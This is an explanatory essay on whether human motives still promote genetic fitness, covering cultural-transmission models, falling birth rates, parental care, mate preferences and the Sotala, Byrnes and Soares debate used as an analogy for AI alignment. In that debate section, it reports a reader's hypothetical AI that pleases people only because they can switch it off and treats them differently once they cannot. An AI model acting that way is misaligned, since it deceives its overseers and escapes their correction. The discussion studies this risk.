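Suppose that people who value a career above a large family have half as many children as others, but are three times as likely to become teachers. Suppose also that each child takes its values from a parent or a teacher with equal probability. While the career value is rare, its share of the population changes in each generation by a factor of

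½ × ½ + ½ × 3 = 1.75

It spreads even though it halves the number of children its holders have, and it eventually settles at three-quarters of the population. If children learned only from their parents, it would die out. (The numbers are invented, and real values don't pass from person to person this neatly.)

### Why selection doesn't prevent harmful copying

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that natural selection can favour copying others even when copying does nothing for a population's average fitness. The foragers who copy one another's knowledge of safe plants until copying no longer gives them an advantage are an example. Selection would reduce copying if people who copied less had more children, but this may not be enough to protect people from ideas that reduce their fitness.

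In Rogers's model, the environment is in one of two states, and each state suits a different behaviour. The right behaviour adds b to an animal's fitness and the wrong one subtracts b. In each generation there is a probability u that the environment is reshuffled, after which either state is equally likely. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a fraction c of the benefit. Copiers imitate a random member of the previous generation. If copying is free and p is the share of copiers in the population, the average gains are

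individual learners: b(1 − c)

copiers: b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

The copiers' gain falls as p rises, because more of them imitate other copiers. If c = 0.5 and u = 0.1, copying spreads until 89 percent of the population are copiers. Both groups then gain 0.5b, the same as everyone gained before there were any copiers. But everyone used to behave in the way that suited the environment, and now about 22 percent do not.

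In this example, behaviour fits the environment less well than it did at the start even though selection has reached equilibrium, so genetic lag isn't the cause. A lag would make the fit worse. If the environment suddenly became more changeable, with u rising from 0.1 to 0.5, the copiers' gain would drop to 0.1b while individual learners still gained 0.5b. Selection would then reduce copying, but only over many generations. Human culture may have created this kind of problem by making people's surroundings change faster, although the model can't show that it did.

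Human culture has clearly done more for people than culture does in the model. Rogers presented this as a puzzle and listed features that the model omits, such as choosing whom to copy. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* finds that the puzzle remains when the model includes people of different ages. Culture raises average fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Rogers also warned that the model is a poor guide to social behaviour, where success depends on what others do, and decisions about marriage and children are largely social. The model does show that culture need not promote fitness just because the ability to learn it evolved.

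### One late burst or a long adjustment

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* places the divergence between human motives and fitness late in history, during "one very fast burst" of technological and cultural change. This change was fast compared with genetic evolution, since ten generations of industrial life are too few for even a strongly favoured new variant to become common.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the rest of this history. Contraception is recent, but the essay points out that people have always had ways to limit their families, including killing or neglecting newborns. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers tend to have small families because children are a burden to people who move often, while farmers have larger ones because children can work. The essay concludes that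 people evolved to weigh children against other things they want, and that they still do so in the same way.

These examples show that modern people are not the first to decide against raising a child, though this doesn't mean such decisions used to reduce fitness. A forager who abandons a newborn may save an older child whom she could not otherwise carry or feed, and so may have more surviving descendants. In a rich society, where parents have fewer children than they could raise, the same way of deciding could leave them with far fewer descendants than possible. A reader who replied to the essay made the similar point that the drives may be the same as ever, but their consequences have changed.

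Archaeologists have also found more bursts of change in the past than the phrase "one very fast burst" suggests. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes long periods of little change interrupted by sudden cultural shifts, with smaller shifts inside the quiet periods. The beginning of farming was one of the large shifts, and the hundreds of genetic changes that followed suggest it left people poorly suited to their new diets and diseases. Such mismatches seem to have appeared and then narrowed many times before the Industrial Revolution.

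This long adjustment is well documented for diet and disease, but there is much less evidence of one for the motives behind reproduction. Yudkowsky's timing is fairly accurate for reproduction, because the large fall in births happened within about two centuries. Contraceptive technology can't be the whole explanation, since births fell across much of Europe decades before the pill.

### Whether selection is catching up

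Some people still have large families in modern conditions. If their children inherit some of that tendency, natural selection should push birth rates up again. Imagine ten women, of whom two have no children, two have one, four have two and two have three. They have 16 children between them, an average of 1.6 each. But larger families contribute more of the next generation, so the average child has a mother with 2.25 children. Daughters who take after their mothers even slightly will tend to have more than 1.6.

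How much more depends on heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015, from the DNA of British and Dutch women, that common genetic variants account for about 10 percent of the differences in number of children. With that figure, the average would rise in one generation by

0.1 × (2.25 − 1.6) = 0.065

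If the rate held steady and nothing else changed, fertility would take almost eight generations, or about 190 years, to rise from 1.6 children to 2.1, roughly what a population needs to replace itself. This is much faster than the 188 generations for a single new variant, because selection can act on many existing variants at once and family sizes differ a great deal.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page applied this reasoning to world population in 2019. United Nations forecasts assumed that birth rates would tend toward a stable long-run level in countries where they had already fallen. Collins and Page assumed instead that fertility is partly heritable, and projected that it would rise as children from larger families made up more of the population. They concluded that world population was unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future. Religious parents who teach their children to want large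 families can produce the same effect without genetic inheritance, if the children stay in the faith.

Even if the projection were right, selection would favour traits that now lead to more children, such as a stronger wish for a baby or a tendency to start a family early, without giving people the goal of spreading their genes.

Studies of living people show that selection continues, but its effects are small compared with those of culture. Jonathan Beauchamp found in 2016 that Americans born between 1931 and 1953 tended to have fewer children if they carried genetic variants associated with more schooling. He estimated that selection was reducing schooling by about a month and a half per generation, while actual schooling was rising far faster. Akbari and colleagues cite a similar finding from Iceland over the past century and note that it is the opposite of the long-term trend in their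 ancient DNA.

Selection can make steady progress only if the same genetic variants keep leading to larger families, and they may not. In 2017 Tropf and colleagues compared seven populations and found that the genetic contribution to number of children was up to 75 percent smaller across populations and periods than within them. Much of what leads to a large family in one time and place apparently doesn't in another. For instance, a variant that makes people forget to take a daily contraceptive pill might lead to more children now, but it would lose that effect once most people switched to an implant that lasts for years.

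## Why people in rich societies have fewer children than they could raise

In 1960 the total fertility rate in the United States was 3.65, meaning that a woman would have that many children if that year's birth rates at each age held throughout her life. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the rate had fallen to 1.57 by 2025. The baby boom makes 1960 an unusually high starting point, but the rate fell even though Americans became much richer and their children became much less likely to die. Animals with more food and safer young usually leave more descendants, so the fall in births is the main evidence that human motives promote fitness less well than they used to.

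### Two centuries of falling birth rates

The demographic transition is the change from high to low death and birth rates, usually with death rates falling first. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the start of the fall in births to the beginning of the nineteenth century in France, and to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Most countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East followed between 1965 and 1985. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a second change began in Europe around 1970. Women started having their first child later, at around 30 in countries such as Germany and Spain, and the average number of children per woman often fell below two.

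Part of the fall in births only offsets the fall in deaths. A woman who has six children and loses three raises the same number as a woman who has three and loses none. Before farming, the human population grew so slowly that the average woman can't have had many more than two children who became parents themselves. A modern family with two children is about that size, but most couples in rich countries could raise more, whereas foragers often couldn't keep more alive.

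The latest edition of the United Nations' population estimates, UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), gives a world rate of 2.25 for 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990. In the 1960s it was about 5. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, and nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, are below 1.4. In more than a tenth, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, women still have four or more children on average. Voronoi's *Total Fertility Rates By Country* puts the extremes in 2024 at 6.03 in Chad and 0.73 in South Korea. INED's *All countries* lists the UN's projections for 2026:

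| Region | Children per woman, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Africa | 3.89 |
| Oceania | 2.12 |
| Asia | 1.87 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.77 |
| Northern America | 1.60 |
| Europe | 1.41 |
| World | 2.23 |

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that global fertility had probably fallen below replacement that year, as Kurs' *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports. As far as they know, this has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics. The global replacement level is slightly above 2.1 children per woman, because in poorer countries more girls die before they can have children.

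### Whether small families lead to more descendants later

Natural selection can favour having fewer children than possible. Suppose a couple could have eight children, of whom two would survive to have families, or four better-fed children, of whom three would. They would have more grandchildren if they had four. Biologists call this a trade-off between quantity and quality, where "quality" means only a child's chances of surviving and reproducing.

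The trade-off seems to have mattered in some earlier populations. *Be Fruitful and Multiply?* (2014) used family records for nearly half a million people in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Quebec. It estimated each couple's fertility from the time between their wedding and their first birth. The most fertile couples had the most children, but couples with intermediate fertility had the most descendants after four generations.

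Many evolutionary demographers have argued that small modern families could work in the same way, as *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains. Parents with few children can give each a better education and a larger inheritance. If these advantages pass down the generations, a small, rich family might eventually have more descendants than a large, poor one. For years the idea rested mainly on theoretical models, but it can be tested because it predicts that people with small or medium-sized families should have the most grandchildren or great-grandchildren.

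Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested this in a 1995 study of 7,107 men interviewed in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. Kaplan and Lancaster summarise the results in the National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003). The men most often had two children, but those with more than twelve had the most grandchildren. Children from large families tended to get less education and earn less, but they had just as many children themselves.

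The Albuquerque study covered only men and could not follow their descendants beyond grandchildren. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) uses better data. Parish archives and national registers allowed the researchers to follow 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants, until 2009. The researchers recorded school marks, university entrance and income, as well as survival to age 16, marriage before 40 and number of children.

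A simple count of descendants in 2009 would have favoured families who had children young, because more of their later generations had already been born. The researchers therefore also estimated each person's fitness as

F = Σ rᵢvᵢ

The sum includes all the person's living descendants. For each one, r is the descendant's relatedness to the person, and v is the number of further children that a Swede of the same age, sex and family size could expect. For example, a grandchild who could expect 1.6 more children adds 1/4 × 1.6, or 0.4.

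Growing up in a small family helped people get ahead. People whose parents had one or two children got school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people whose parents had seven or more, and their incomes were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The advantage in education was largest in families already well off. It was still detectable two generations later, but by then the size of the original family explained only 0.3 percent of the differences in education, compared with 2.0 percent at first.

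People in the Uppsala group who had more children also had more grandchildren and higher estimated fitness, and both kept rising up to the largest families. Members of the group, including those who died young, had 1.7 children on average, and those children had 1.8 each. At that rate, someone with two children would have 3.6 grandchildren and someone with six would have 10.8.

People who have six children probably differ from people who have two in health, beliefs or how much they want a family. The study therefore doesn't show exactly how many more descendants a particular couple would have gained by having more children. It also covers only one part of a country with a strong welfare state, and its results don't rule out that wealth protects families in some rare disaster. But that protection would have to be very large to make up for having a third as many grandchildren, so the Swedish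 results make it unlikely that small families are a hidden way of maximising fitness.

### Men's income and number of children

Wealthier people have more children in many small-scale societies, and *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that the link with material wealth is particularly strong for men. But Kaplan and Lancaster found that men in Albuquerque who earned more did not have more children. They regard this, along with small families, as a sign that modern people do not maximise fitness.

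Other evidence suggests that status still helps men to reproduce. Liu and Lummaa (2013) cite studies from eight countries, including Sweden, Britain and the United States, that found low-status men were more likely never to marry. In the Uppsala group, people from higher-status families had slightly more children, especially the men, mostly because low-status men were more often childless. The difference between the top and bottom classes was about 0.16 standard deviations. The next generation showed no difference. By 2009, the generation after that showed a small difference in the opposite direction, because higher-status families had their children later.

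Among women the pattern is often reversed. In an American survey, women aged 35 to 44 in 1990 had an average of 2.77 children if they had not finished high school, 1.95 if they had a bachelor's degree and 1.43 if they had a graduate degree. Ambition may therefore still raise a man's fitness by making him more likely to find a partner, while the years of study and work that come with it tend to lower a woman's. Even for men, the benefit is mostly having a small family rather than none, although a rich man could afford to raise many more children.

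### Costs, relatives, norms and late starts

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* groups evolutionary explanations by whether they explain how small families began, how they spread or why they persist, so several could be right at once.

Kaplan and colleagues start with what it takes to raise a child who can compete with others. Forager children take many years to learn to hunt and gather well, and they eat more than they produce until they are nearly adults. They argue that natural selection made parents sensitive to how much children gain from training, and gave people a desire for status, which used to go along with having more surviving children. Among foragers, wealth was mostly food, and a better-fed mother conceived again sooner, so extra wealth led to extra births without anyone planning them. Money does not have this effect on the body, and parents can spend any amount of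 it on education.

The number of children a couple can afford is

N = I / q

where I is the income they devote to children and q is what they think each child needs. If I triples from 100 to 300 while q rises from 20 to 150, the number of children falls from five to two, even though the couple is richer. (These numbers are invented.) American wages gave parents a reason to raise q. The pay of men with graduate degrees was about 2.3 times that of men who had left school after the elementary years in 1958, and more than 3.5 times by 1990.

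The Uppsala results fit this explanation well, because small families improved children's education and income but not their fitness. It may also help explain why subsidies have had limited effect. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, but its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. If parents are competing for places at good schools, giving all of them more money may only raise the amount each child seems to need. But nobody knows how low the rate would be without the subsidies.

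Another explanation is that people now spend less time with relatives. A woman's siblings gain inclusive fitness if they help her to have more children, but her colleagues don't. If natural selection gave people even a slight tendency to encourage their relatives to have children, this encouragement would have been common in villages where most people were related, and much rarer in cities. Each conversation might have little effect, but in models of cultural change a weak bias can shift a community's norms over many years. It is hard to tell how much this encouragement matters. Relatives also help with childcare, so living far from them makes children more expensive, and people moved to cities, spent longer at school and lost touch with their relatives at about the same time.

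People may also have small families because they copy those they admire, as Boyd and Richerson proposed. India's fertility rate is now 1.9, according to Eastern Mirror's *India’s population reaches 1.46 billion, sees decline in fertility rate* (2025). That is about half the American rate in 1960, although the average Indian is still poorer than the average American was then. Wealth therefore can't be the whole reason for small families. But Indian parents may also be responding to the rising value of education, so the comparison does not show that copying is the cause.

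Some people have fewer children than they want. More educated Americans in Kaplan and colleagues' data tended to marry late and wait before having children, and by then some found it hard to conceive. Better contraception lowers the average further by preventing unplanned births that would have offset this shortfall. Suppose ten couples each want two children, but three start too late and have only one. If three others have an unplanned third child, the average is still 2.0. If contraception prevents those three births, the average falls to 1.7, although nobody wants fewer children than before.

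These couples still want children. They have fewer than they planned because education and careers take up the years in which it is easiest to conceive, a conflict few ancestral women faced in the same form. But even if every couple had the two children it wanted, that would still be far fewer than most could raise.

### Limiting families before modern contraception

The pill came too late to explain the small families in Uppsala or the start of the fall in births across Europe. It reached Sweden in the mid-1960s, when even the youngest women in the group were about 35 and most had already had their children. Before then, couples could limit births through withdrawal, abstinence, condoms and abortion.

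Parents in many earlier societies also limited how many children they raised. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, by Kaj Sotala, takes its examples from the textbook *The Anthropology of Childhood*. According to the textbook, the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about one child in five, and the Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed each family only three children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 38 percent of recorded births ended in infanticide, according to fieldwork that Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy published in 1984.

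The details of the Ayoreo case weaken it as evidence of a preference for small families. Ayoreo women usually had several brief relationships before settling down with one man, and they often buried babies from these early relationships at birth. A young woman without a partner might lose little fitness by waiting to raise children, and could even gain some, if her later children were much more likely to survive. The figures also do not show how many children Ayoreo women eventually raised.

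Sotala also suggests that rich societies may be returning to the small families of foragers, but the evidence that foragers have smaller families than farmers is mixed. Kenneth Campbell and James Wood found no significant difference in average fertility between the two groups in a 1988 survey, according to Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993). A later comparison of related cultures found about 0.2 more births per woman for every 10 percent increase in dependence on farming. Even if foragers had somewhat fewer children than farmers, they generally had far more than the 1.41 per woman that the UN projects for Europe.

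Inherited property may have weakened the link between wealth and fitness long before modern contraception. Kaplan and Lancaster suggest that when people began to own herds and land they could leave to their children, they may for the first time have had fewer descendants than they could. Some herders seem to marry fewer wives than they can afford, so that each child inherits more. In late medieval and early modern Europe, wealthy families often left most of their property to one son and sent other children to monasteries and convents, sometimes as reserves in case the heir died. Even so, for most of this period richer people married younger and had more children. Many rich women hired wet-nurses and, because breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy, could give birth almost every year, while the wet-nurses had children about four years apart.

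Modern contraception greatly weakened one part of the link between human motives and fitness, the part between wanting sex and having children, but this history contradicts the simple claim that contraception broke the whole link. Couples who wanted no more children once had to give up sex, use unreliable methods, or resort to abortion or infanticide. With an implant that lasts for years, a couple has to decide to have a child, so the number of births depends much more on how much people want children compared with other things.

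## Which evolved motives survived industrialisation

If the number of births now depends mostly on how much people want children, it matters whether that wish has weakened. People might have small families because they care less about children than their ancestors did, or they might care just as much but live in a world where caring leads to fewer descendants. Surveys and diaries can partly separate these explanations, but hardly any go back further than about 1930. The countries with the best data were already industrial by then, so there is little direct evidence of what people wanted before industrialisation.

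Researchers often fill this gap by comparing present-day societies, using the less industrial ones as a rough guide to the past. This can mislead, since a poor country today has mobile phones, vaccines and schools that no country had in 1750. Mate preferences allow a partial check on the method, because researchers have compared them across many countries and also tracked them over time in a few.

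### Time with children

The best long series on parental care comes from diaries in which people write down everything they do in a day. *Educational Gradients in Parents' Child-Care Time Across Countries, 1965–2012* (Dotti Sani and Treas, 2016) analysed diaries from 122,271 parents in 11 Western countries who had at least one child under 13. Child care included feeding and washing children, playing with them, helping with homework and supervising them. The average mother spent an estimated 54 minutes a day on it in 1965 and 104 minutes in 2012. For fathers, the estimate rose from 16 minutes to 59. These figures hold the number of children and parents' employment constant, so changes in family size and jobs don't explain the increase.

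Parents with more education increased their time the most:

| Minutes of child care per day | 1965 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers with higher education | about 50 | 123 |
| Mothers with less education | about 50 | 94 |
| Fathers with higher education | 18 | 74 |
| Fathers with less education | 15 | 50 |

The pattern was not universal. French mothers spent less time on child care as the years passed, and the gap between education groups did not clearly widen in every country. But a review of time diaries from 14 countries, published on the economics site VoxEU, also found that more educated parents generally spend more time on their children.

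Educated parents do more child care than others, even though they lose more pay for each hour they don't work and can more easily afford babysitters. Dotti Sani and Treas think this is because of a new ideal of intensive parenting, which educated parents took up first and which also sets them apart from other classes.

Child-care time nearly doubled for mothers and more than tripled for fathers in about two generations, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. An unchanged drive to look after children could produce this increase if society came to expect more of parents. Time diaries can't show whether the drive is as strong as it was, because a father who enjoys helping with homework and one who feels obliged to help record the same entry. But they make it unlikely that families are small because people have lost interest in children. Among foragers, extra care could decide whether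 a child lived. In a rich country almost all children survive anyway, so an extra hour of reading together may help a child at school but probably adds very little to the number of grandchildren.

### Relatives

*Family Matters* (Ko, Pick, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) examined how people in 27 societies rate their social goals. People generally put family first, including caring for relatives and keeping a long-term partner, and rated finding a new partner fairly low. Students, single people and men cared more about finding a partner than others did, but even they rated caring for relatives as more important. A *Corrigendum* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2021) reported that errors in coding the Spanish data affected some results. These errors probably make little difference to the overall ranking, since the study included 26 other societies.

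These ratings are good evidence that people in very different economies still say family matters most. They are weak evidence about whether industrialisation changed how much people value family, because there are no comparable ratings from before it and "family comes first" is a respectable answer almost everywhere. They also don't measure how much people will give up for a relative. Someone who lives far from their relatives can rate family very highly and do little to help them.

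### Choosing a partner

In 1989 the psychologist David Buss published a survey of more than 10,000 people in 37 cultures. Both sexes ranked kindness and intelligence highest. Women rated good financial prospects as more important than men did in 36 of the 37 cultures, and men rated good looks as more important than women did in 34. Buss proposed that because pregnancy makes women's minimum investment in a child much larger than men's, selection favoured women who chose partners able to provide for a family and men who were attracted to signs of fertility.

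*Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with 14,399 people, who described their ideal partner on scales from 1 to 7. On average, women wanted better financial prospects than men did (5.48 against 5.11), and men wanted a more attractive partner than women did (5.85 against 5.56). But both sexes rated kindness, intelligence and health above financial prospects and attractiveness. A statistical model given only a person's five ratings predicted their sex correctly only 63 percent of the time.

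A rival theory attributes these differences to the roles that societies give men and women, so the differences should be smaller where the sexes are more equal. Walter and colleagues found that couples were closer in age in more equal countries, but equality did not reliably predict the differences in what people wanted in a partner.

The two surveys are limited evidence that mate preferences barely respond to social change, because they used different questions and many of the people in the later one were students. The gap between men's and women's preferences could also stay stable even if both changed a lot, as long as they changed together.

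Repeated surveys show such changes. *A half century of mate preferences* (Buss, Shackelford and colleagues, 2001) compared Americans' answers to one questionnaire at six points between 1939 and 1996. Love and mutual attraction, good looks and financial prospects became more important to both sexes, and the importance of financial prospects rose especially among men. Men came to care far less about a partner's domestic skills. Men's and women's rankings were more alike in 1996 than at any earlier point. *What men and women want in marriage* (Roser, 2016) shows that by 2008 both sexes ranked love first and chastity last.

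Money also became more important in China. According to *Change in Chinese mating preferences sparked by expanding economy* (2011), young adults cared more about a partner's financial prospects than people had in a 1983 survey. In France the trend went the other way. Readers of the hunting magazine *Le Chasseur Français* placed hundreds of thousands of marriage advertisements between 1928 and 1994. At first they asked mainly for a partner with money, property or a good job, and by the end they asked mainly for a pleasant personality. Their preferences changed little during the Depression or just after the Second World War, and shifted most around 1970, when more French women were taking jobs and the pill had recently become legal. Advertisers are not a random sample and may word their wishes more tactfully than people answering a questionnaire, so the contrast with America and China may be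 smaller than it looks.

Comparing countries at one moment can't show how preferences change. The 45-country survey found a widespread difference between men and women, but it could not have revealed that chastity had fallen to the bottom of the American list. Records of change over time suggest that the qualities people look for in a partner stay broadly the same, while their order of importance can change a great deal within a lifetime. However, even the longest of these records begins when the country was already industrial.

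### Status and appetite

No comparable series measures how much people want status, so the evidence is indirect, such as the continuing appeal of partners with good prospects and the use of intensive parenting as a mark of class. Better evidence would be hard to get because the ways of gaining status have changed so much. In the comments on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala imagines a tribal warrior who finds modern life shameful because it offers no glory in battle. Sotala thinks the warrior might change his mind after learning that modern people have other ways to earn love, respect and power. This is plausible, but the example also shows why it is hard to test whether the desire for status has survived. If both raiding a neighbouring village and writing a thesis count as seeking status, almost any change in behaviour is compatible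 with an unchanged motive.

Appetite is easier to recognise, although the evidence is everyday observation rather than long-term measurements. People still get hungry and like sweet things. Many now take drugs such as Ozempic to reduce their hunger, which they would have little reason to do if hunger had faded as food became plentiful. The effect of appetite has changed, because where food is never short, eating well beyond the day's needs can make people ill.

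### Sotala's argument from persistence

Sotala uses this kind of persistence to draw the opposite conclusion from the one usually drawn from human evolution. Besides the sex drive, selection gave people a wish to have children and a wish to protect them, along with many desires that have little to do with children, such as enjoying stories or feeling competent. Sotala argues that people still have all these desires, and that culture only changes how much weight each one gets. Computer games are new, for instance, but people play them for the same reasons that their ancestors told stories and practised skills. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, 22 percent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78 percent had children or wanted them.

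On this view, training an AI to care about people corresponds to selecting humans to care about their offspring, and humans still care about them even though human abilities have grown enormously. Sotala concludes that the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that trained values last. An AI might even do better than humans, because its developers could train it toward one goal from the start, whereas people have always had to weigh children against other things they want. Sotala is cautious about this conclusion and thinks there are more direct arguments about AI than analogies with evolution.

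The 78 percent figure counts a person who wants one child the same as a person who wants eight. It is evidence that the wish for children is still common, but not that the wish is strong enough to produce as many children as it once did.

One reader accepted nearly all of Sotala's facts but replied that the warning is about old drives having new effects. The reader applied this to an AI that pleases people only as a way to get something else it wants, because they can switch it off if they are unhappy with it. Once people can no longer switch it off, it treats them very differently, even though its motives have not changed.

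This reply led Sotala to separate two versions of the argument:

- In the weak version, a drive goes on doing whatever it does, regardless of why selection or training produced it. Developers therefore can't assume that an AI's behaviour will still serve their purpose when conditions change enough.
- In the strong version, the human record gives a positive reason to expect behaviour to depart from the intended goal so far "as to become practically unrecognizable".

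Sotala accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one. Birth rates have fallen, but Sotala gives more weight to the fact that most people still want and plan for children. Sotala adds that the fall is recent and may not last.

The reader answered that the warning depends only on the weak version. Some drives, such as blinking, come with a fixed behaviour. Others, such as curiosity and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do, so new knowledge can change their behaviour very quickly. For nearly all of history nobody could wipe out a disease, and then people with the same drives eradicated smallpox. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the eradication effort perfectly well and might have cheered the doctors. If an AI extended its values to new situations in the same way, people would generally be happy with the result.

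Both descriptions of smallpox are accurate, but they apply different tests. Sotala asks whether ancestors would recognise the motives of their descendants, and they probably would, because they had the same drives. A developer needs to know whether the results still match what training was for, and an AI could keep all its original drives and still fail that test. The human record gives some reason to expect an AI's drives to last, whether they are the intended drives or proxies. How reassuring that is depends on whether training produced the intended ones.

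### What a designer would not have expected

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes well. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives, tests them in Africa, adjusts the design and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people still like sweet food and sex, as she intended. Byrnes concedes this to Sotala, but argues that a great deal of what people now do and want would astonish her.

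Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky or the exact design of a tattoo. Ev could perhaps have foreseen that people would have beliefs and fashions, but not these particular ones.

People also use drugs to change the drives and bodies Ev gave them. They take Ozempic because they dislike how their hunger works, Adderall because they dislike how their attention works, and hormonal contraceptives because they don't want sex to lead to pregnancy. Ev might have partly foreseen this, since people in her test population already had some mind-altering drugs and ways to avoid pregnancy. But these drugs weaken one reason for expecting drives to persist, which is that an inherited appetite used to be more or less permanent. A person can now reduce one within weeks, usually to satisfy other desires.

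Byrnes's largest group of surprises consists of things that satisfy drives more directly than anything in Ev's test environment did. It includes ice cream, video games, social media and the opioid fentanyl. Byrnes thinks culture tends to drift in this direction as technology improves, although individuals often resist. For example, many people do not want to try cocaine even though they know it would be intensely pleasurable.

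Anyone who looks for surprises can easily find them, and a list of things Ev would have expected could be just as long. People still fall in love, quarrel over rank and sit up at night with sick children. But Byrnes's examples usefully correct Sotala's, because they show how little we can predict about people's behaviour from a list of their drives. Someone who knew in detail how humans enjoy sweetness and exploring new places would still have had trouble predicting diet cola or video games set in imaginary countries.

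### What seems to make a motive last

Parental care and love have survived industrialisation better than the history of the sweet tooth might suggest. One possible reason is that the objects of these motives, such as babies and potential partners, are still present. This must matter somewhat, but the evidence can't show how much, because nearly every motive discussed here still has its original object. Relatives are a partial exception, since many people now see little of theirs, yet people still rate family as their highest priority. The presence of the original object also isn't enough to keep behaviour directed at it, since male jewel beetles around Dongara tried to mate with bottles while there were still females in the area.

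A motive may also be more likely to survive if it is hard to satisfy with a substitute. A sweetener only has to activate a few receptors on the tongue, while a convincing substitute for a friend or a child would have to respond appropriately for years. Byrnes suggests that this is why people's most cherished values still centre on other people, and that puppies and social media have so far exploited social drives only a little. This fits the examples, but there are few of them, and nobody has measured how hard different drives are to satisfy with substitutes. AI companions may provide a test. Byrnes noted that one provider, Character.ai, was already reporting 20,000 queries a second, and worried about what would happen when such companions had expressive faces and voices. If people who used them heavily put much less effort into friendship and love, it would suggest that these motives had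 lasted partly because there was no good substitute.

The evidence that society can strengthen or weaken a motive is better, because it includes changes that can be dated. Parents spent more time with their children as expectations of parents rose, and the increase began among those most exposed to the new ideal. Americans came to value chastity and housekeeping less in a partner, and people placing personal ads in France changed what they asked for at a time of rapid change in women's work and family life. These are correlations, and changes in behaviour can also change norms. They also don't show that social support keeps a motive useful for fitness. Educated parents spend the most time with their children but also tend to have fewer of them, and the same social pressures may encourage both.

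## Whether humans are misaligned with genetic fitness

People still have most of the drives their ancestors had, but in rich countries those drives lead to far fewer children than people could raise. Whether this makes humans misaligned with genetic fitness depends on whether one looks at what people want, how many descendants they have, or how large the human population is. People who disagree about the answer have often been talking about different ones of these.

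### What people would refuse

In October 2022, Soares tried to separate his claim that people trade fitness off against other things from two claims about AI that people kept confusing with it. One is his warning about an AI that cares about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. The other is that AIs will not, by default, leave humanity a significant share of the universe out of a spirit of cooperation.

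To support the claim about people, Soares imagines an operation that replaces someone's enjoyment of scenery and art with a reasoning module. The module is better at what the enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading people to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If losing a taste for art would put off potential partners, the surgeon makes the person just enough more attractive to compensate. Soares would refuse the operation, though someone whose only goal was fitness would accept it.

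In a harsher version, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. This would be about the best possible offer for a fitness maximiser, but most people would find it abhorrent. Soares would refuse too, and fear of death can't be his only reason. He says he would gladly accept if the replacement pursued what he values, though partly because he would expect it to bring him back. He also points out that parents would probably still love a child who gave up DNA and moved to a computer.

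These cases are good evidence about what people value, but they don't show how many descendants those values lead to. Soares mentions the reasonable counterargument that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would already have made any such change. That may have been true for most of human history, but for men today, a strong wish to donate sperm would be a fairly small change that could have a large effect.

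### Sperm donation as a test

Tooby and Cosmides had already noted that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas a man trying to maximise his offspring would pay the sperm bank. The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised this as a challenge in the comments on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Some donors have hundreds of children, and Gwern thinks they differ from other men only in having an unusual urge to have many offspring. A man who reads the comment knows that he could multiply his fitness a hundredfold with little effort by donating, but he doesn't donate.

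Becoming a sperm donor is difficult. Pacey, Pennings and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men*, examined every application to the sperm bank Cryos in Denmark and the United States during 2018 and 2019. The bank released samples for use from only 444 applicants, or 3.8 percent. The rate was 6.5 percent in Denmark and 1.0 percent in the United States. The bank rejected men for family illnesses, genetic test results and sperm that survived freezing poorly, among other things. It paid accepted donors about €65 to €70 per sample.

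But 55 percent of the applicants dropped out by withdrawing, not replying, missing an appointment or failing to return a questionnaire. The bank's figures for each stage allow a rough estimate of the chances of a man who never gave up. Suppose that the men who dropped out would have passed each remaining stage as often as the men who stayed. Multiplying the pass rates for the six stages gives

0.81 × 0.78 × 0.32 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.92 ≈ 0.14

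If an accepted donor fathers 20 children (an invented figure), a man who applies and sees the process through can expect 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 children. That is more than most men in rich countries have without donating. The estimate may be too high, since some men probably dropped out because they expected to fail. Many countries also limit the number of children per donor, and each applicant could expect far fewer children if millions of men applied. Even so, men who wanted above all to spread their genes would compete for the places, and the banks could charge them to donate.

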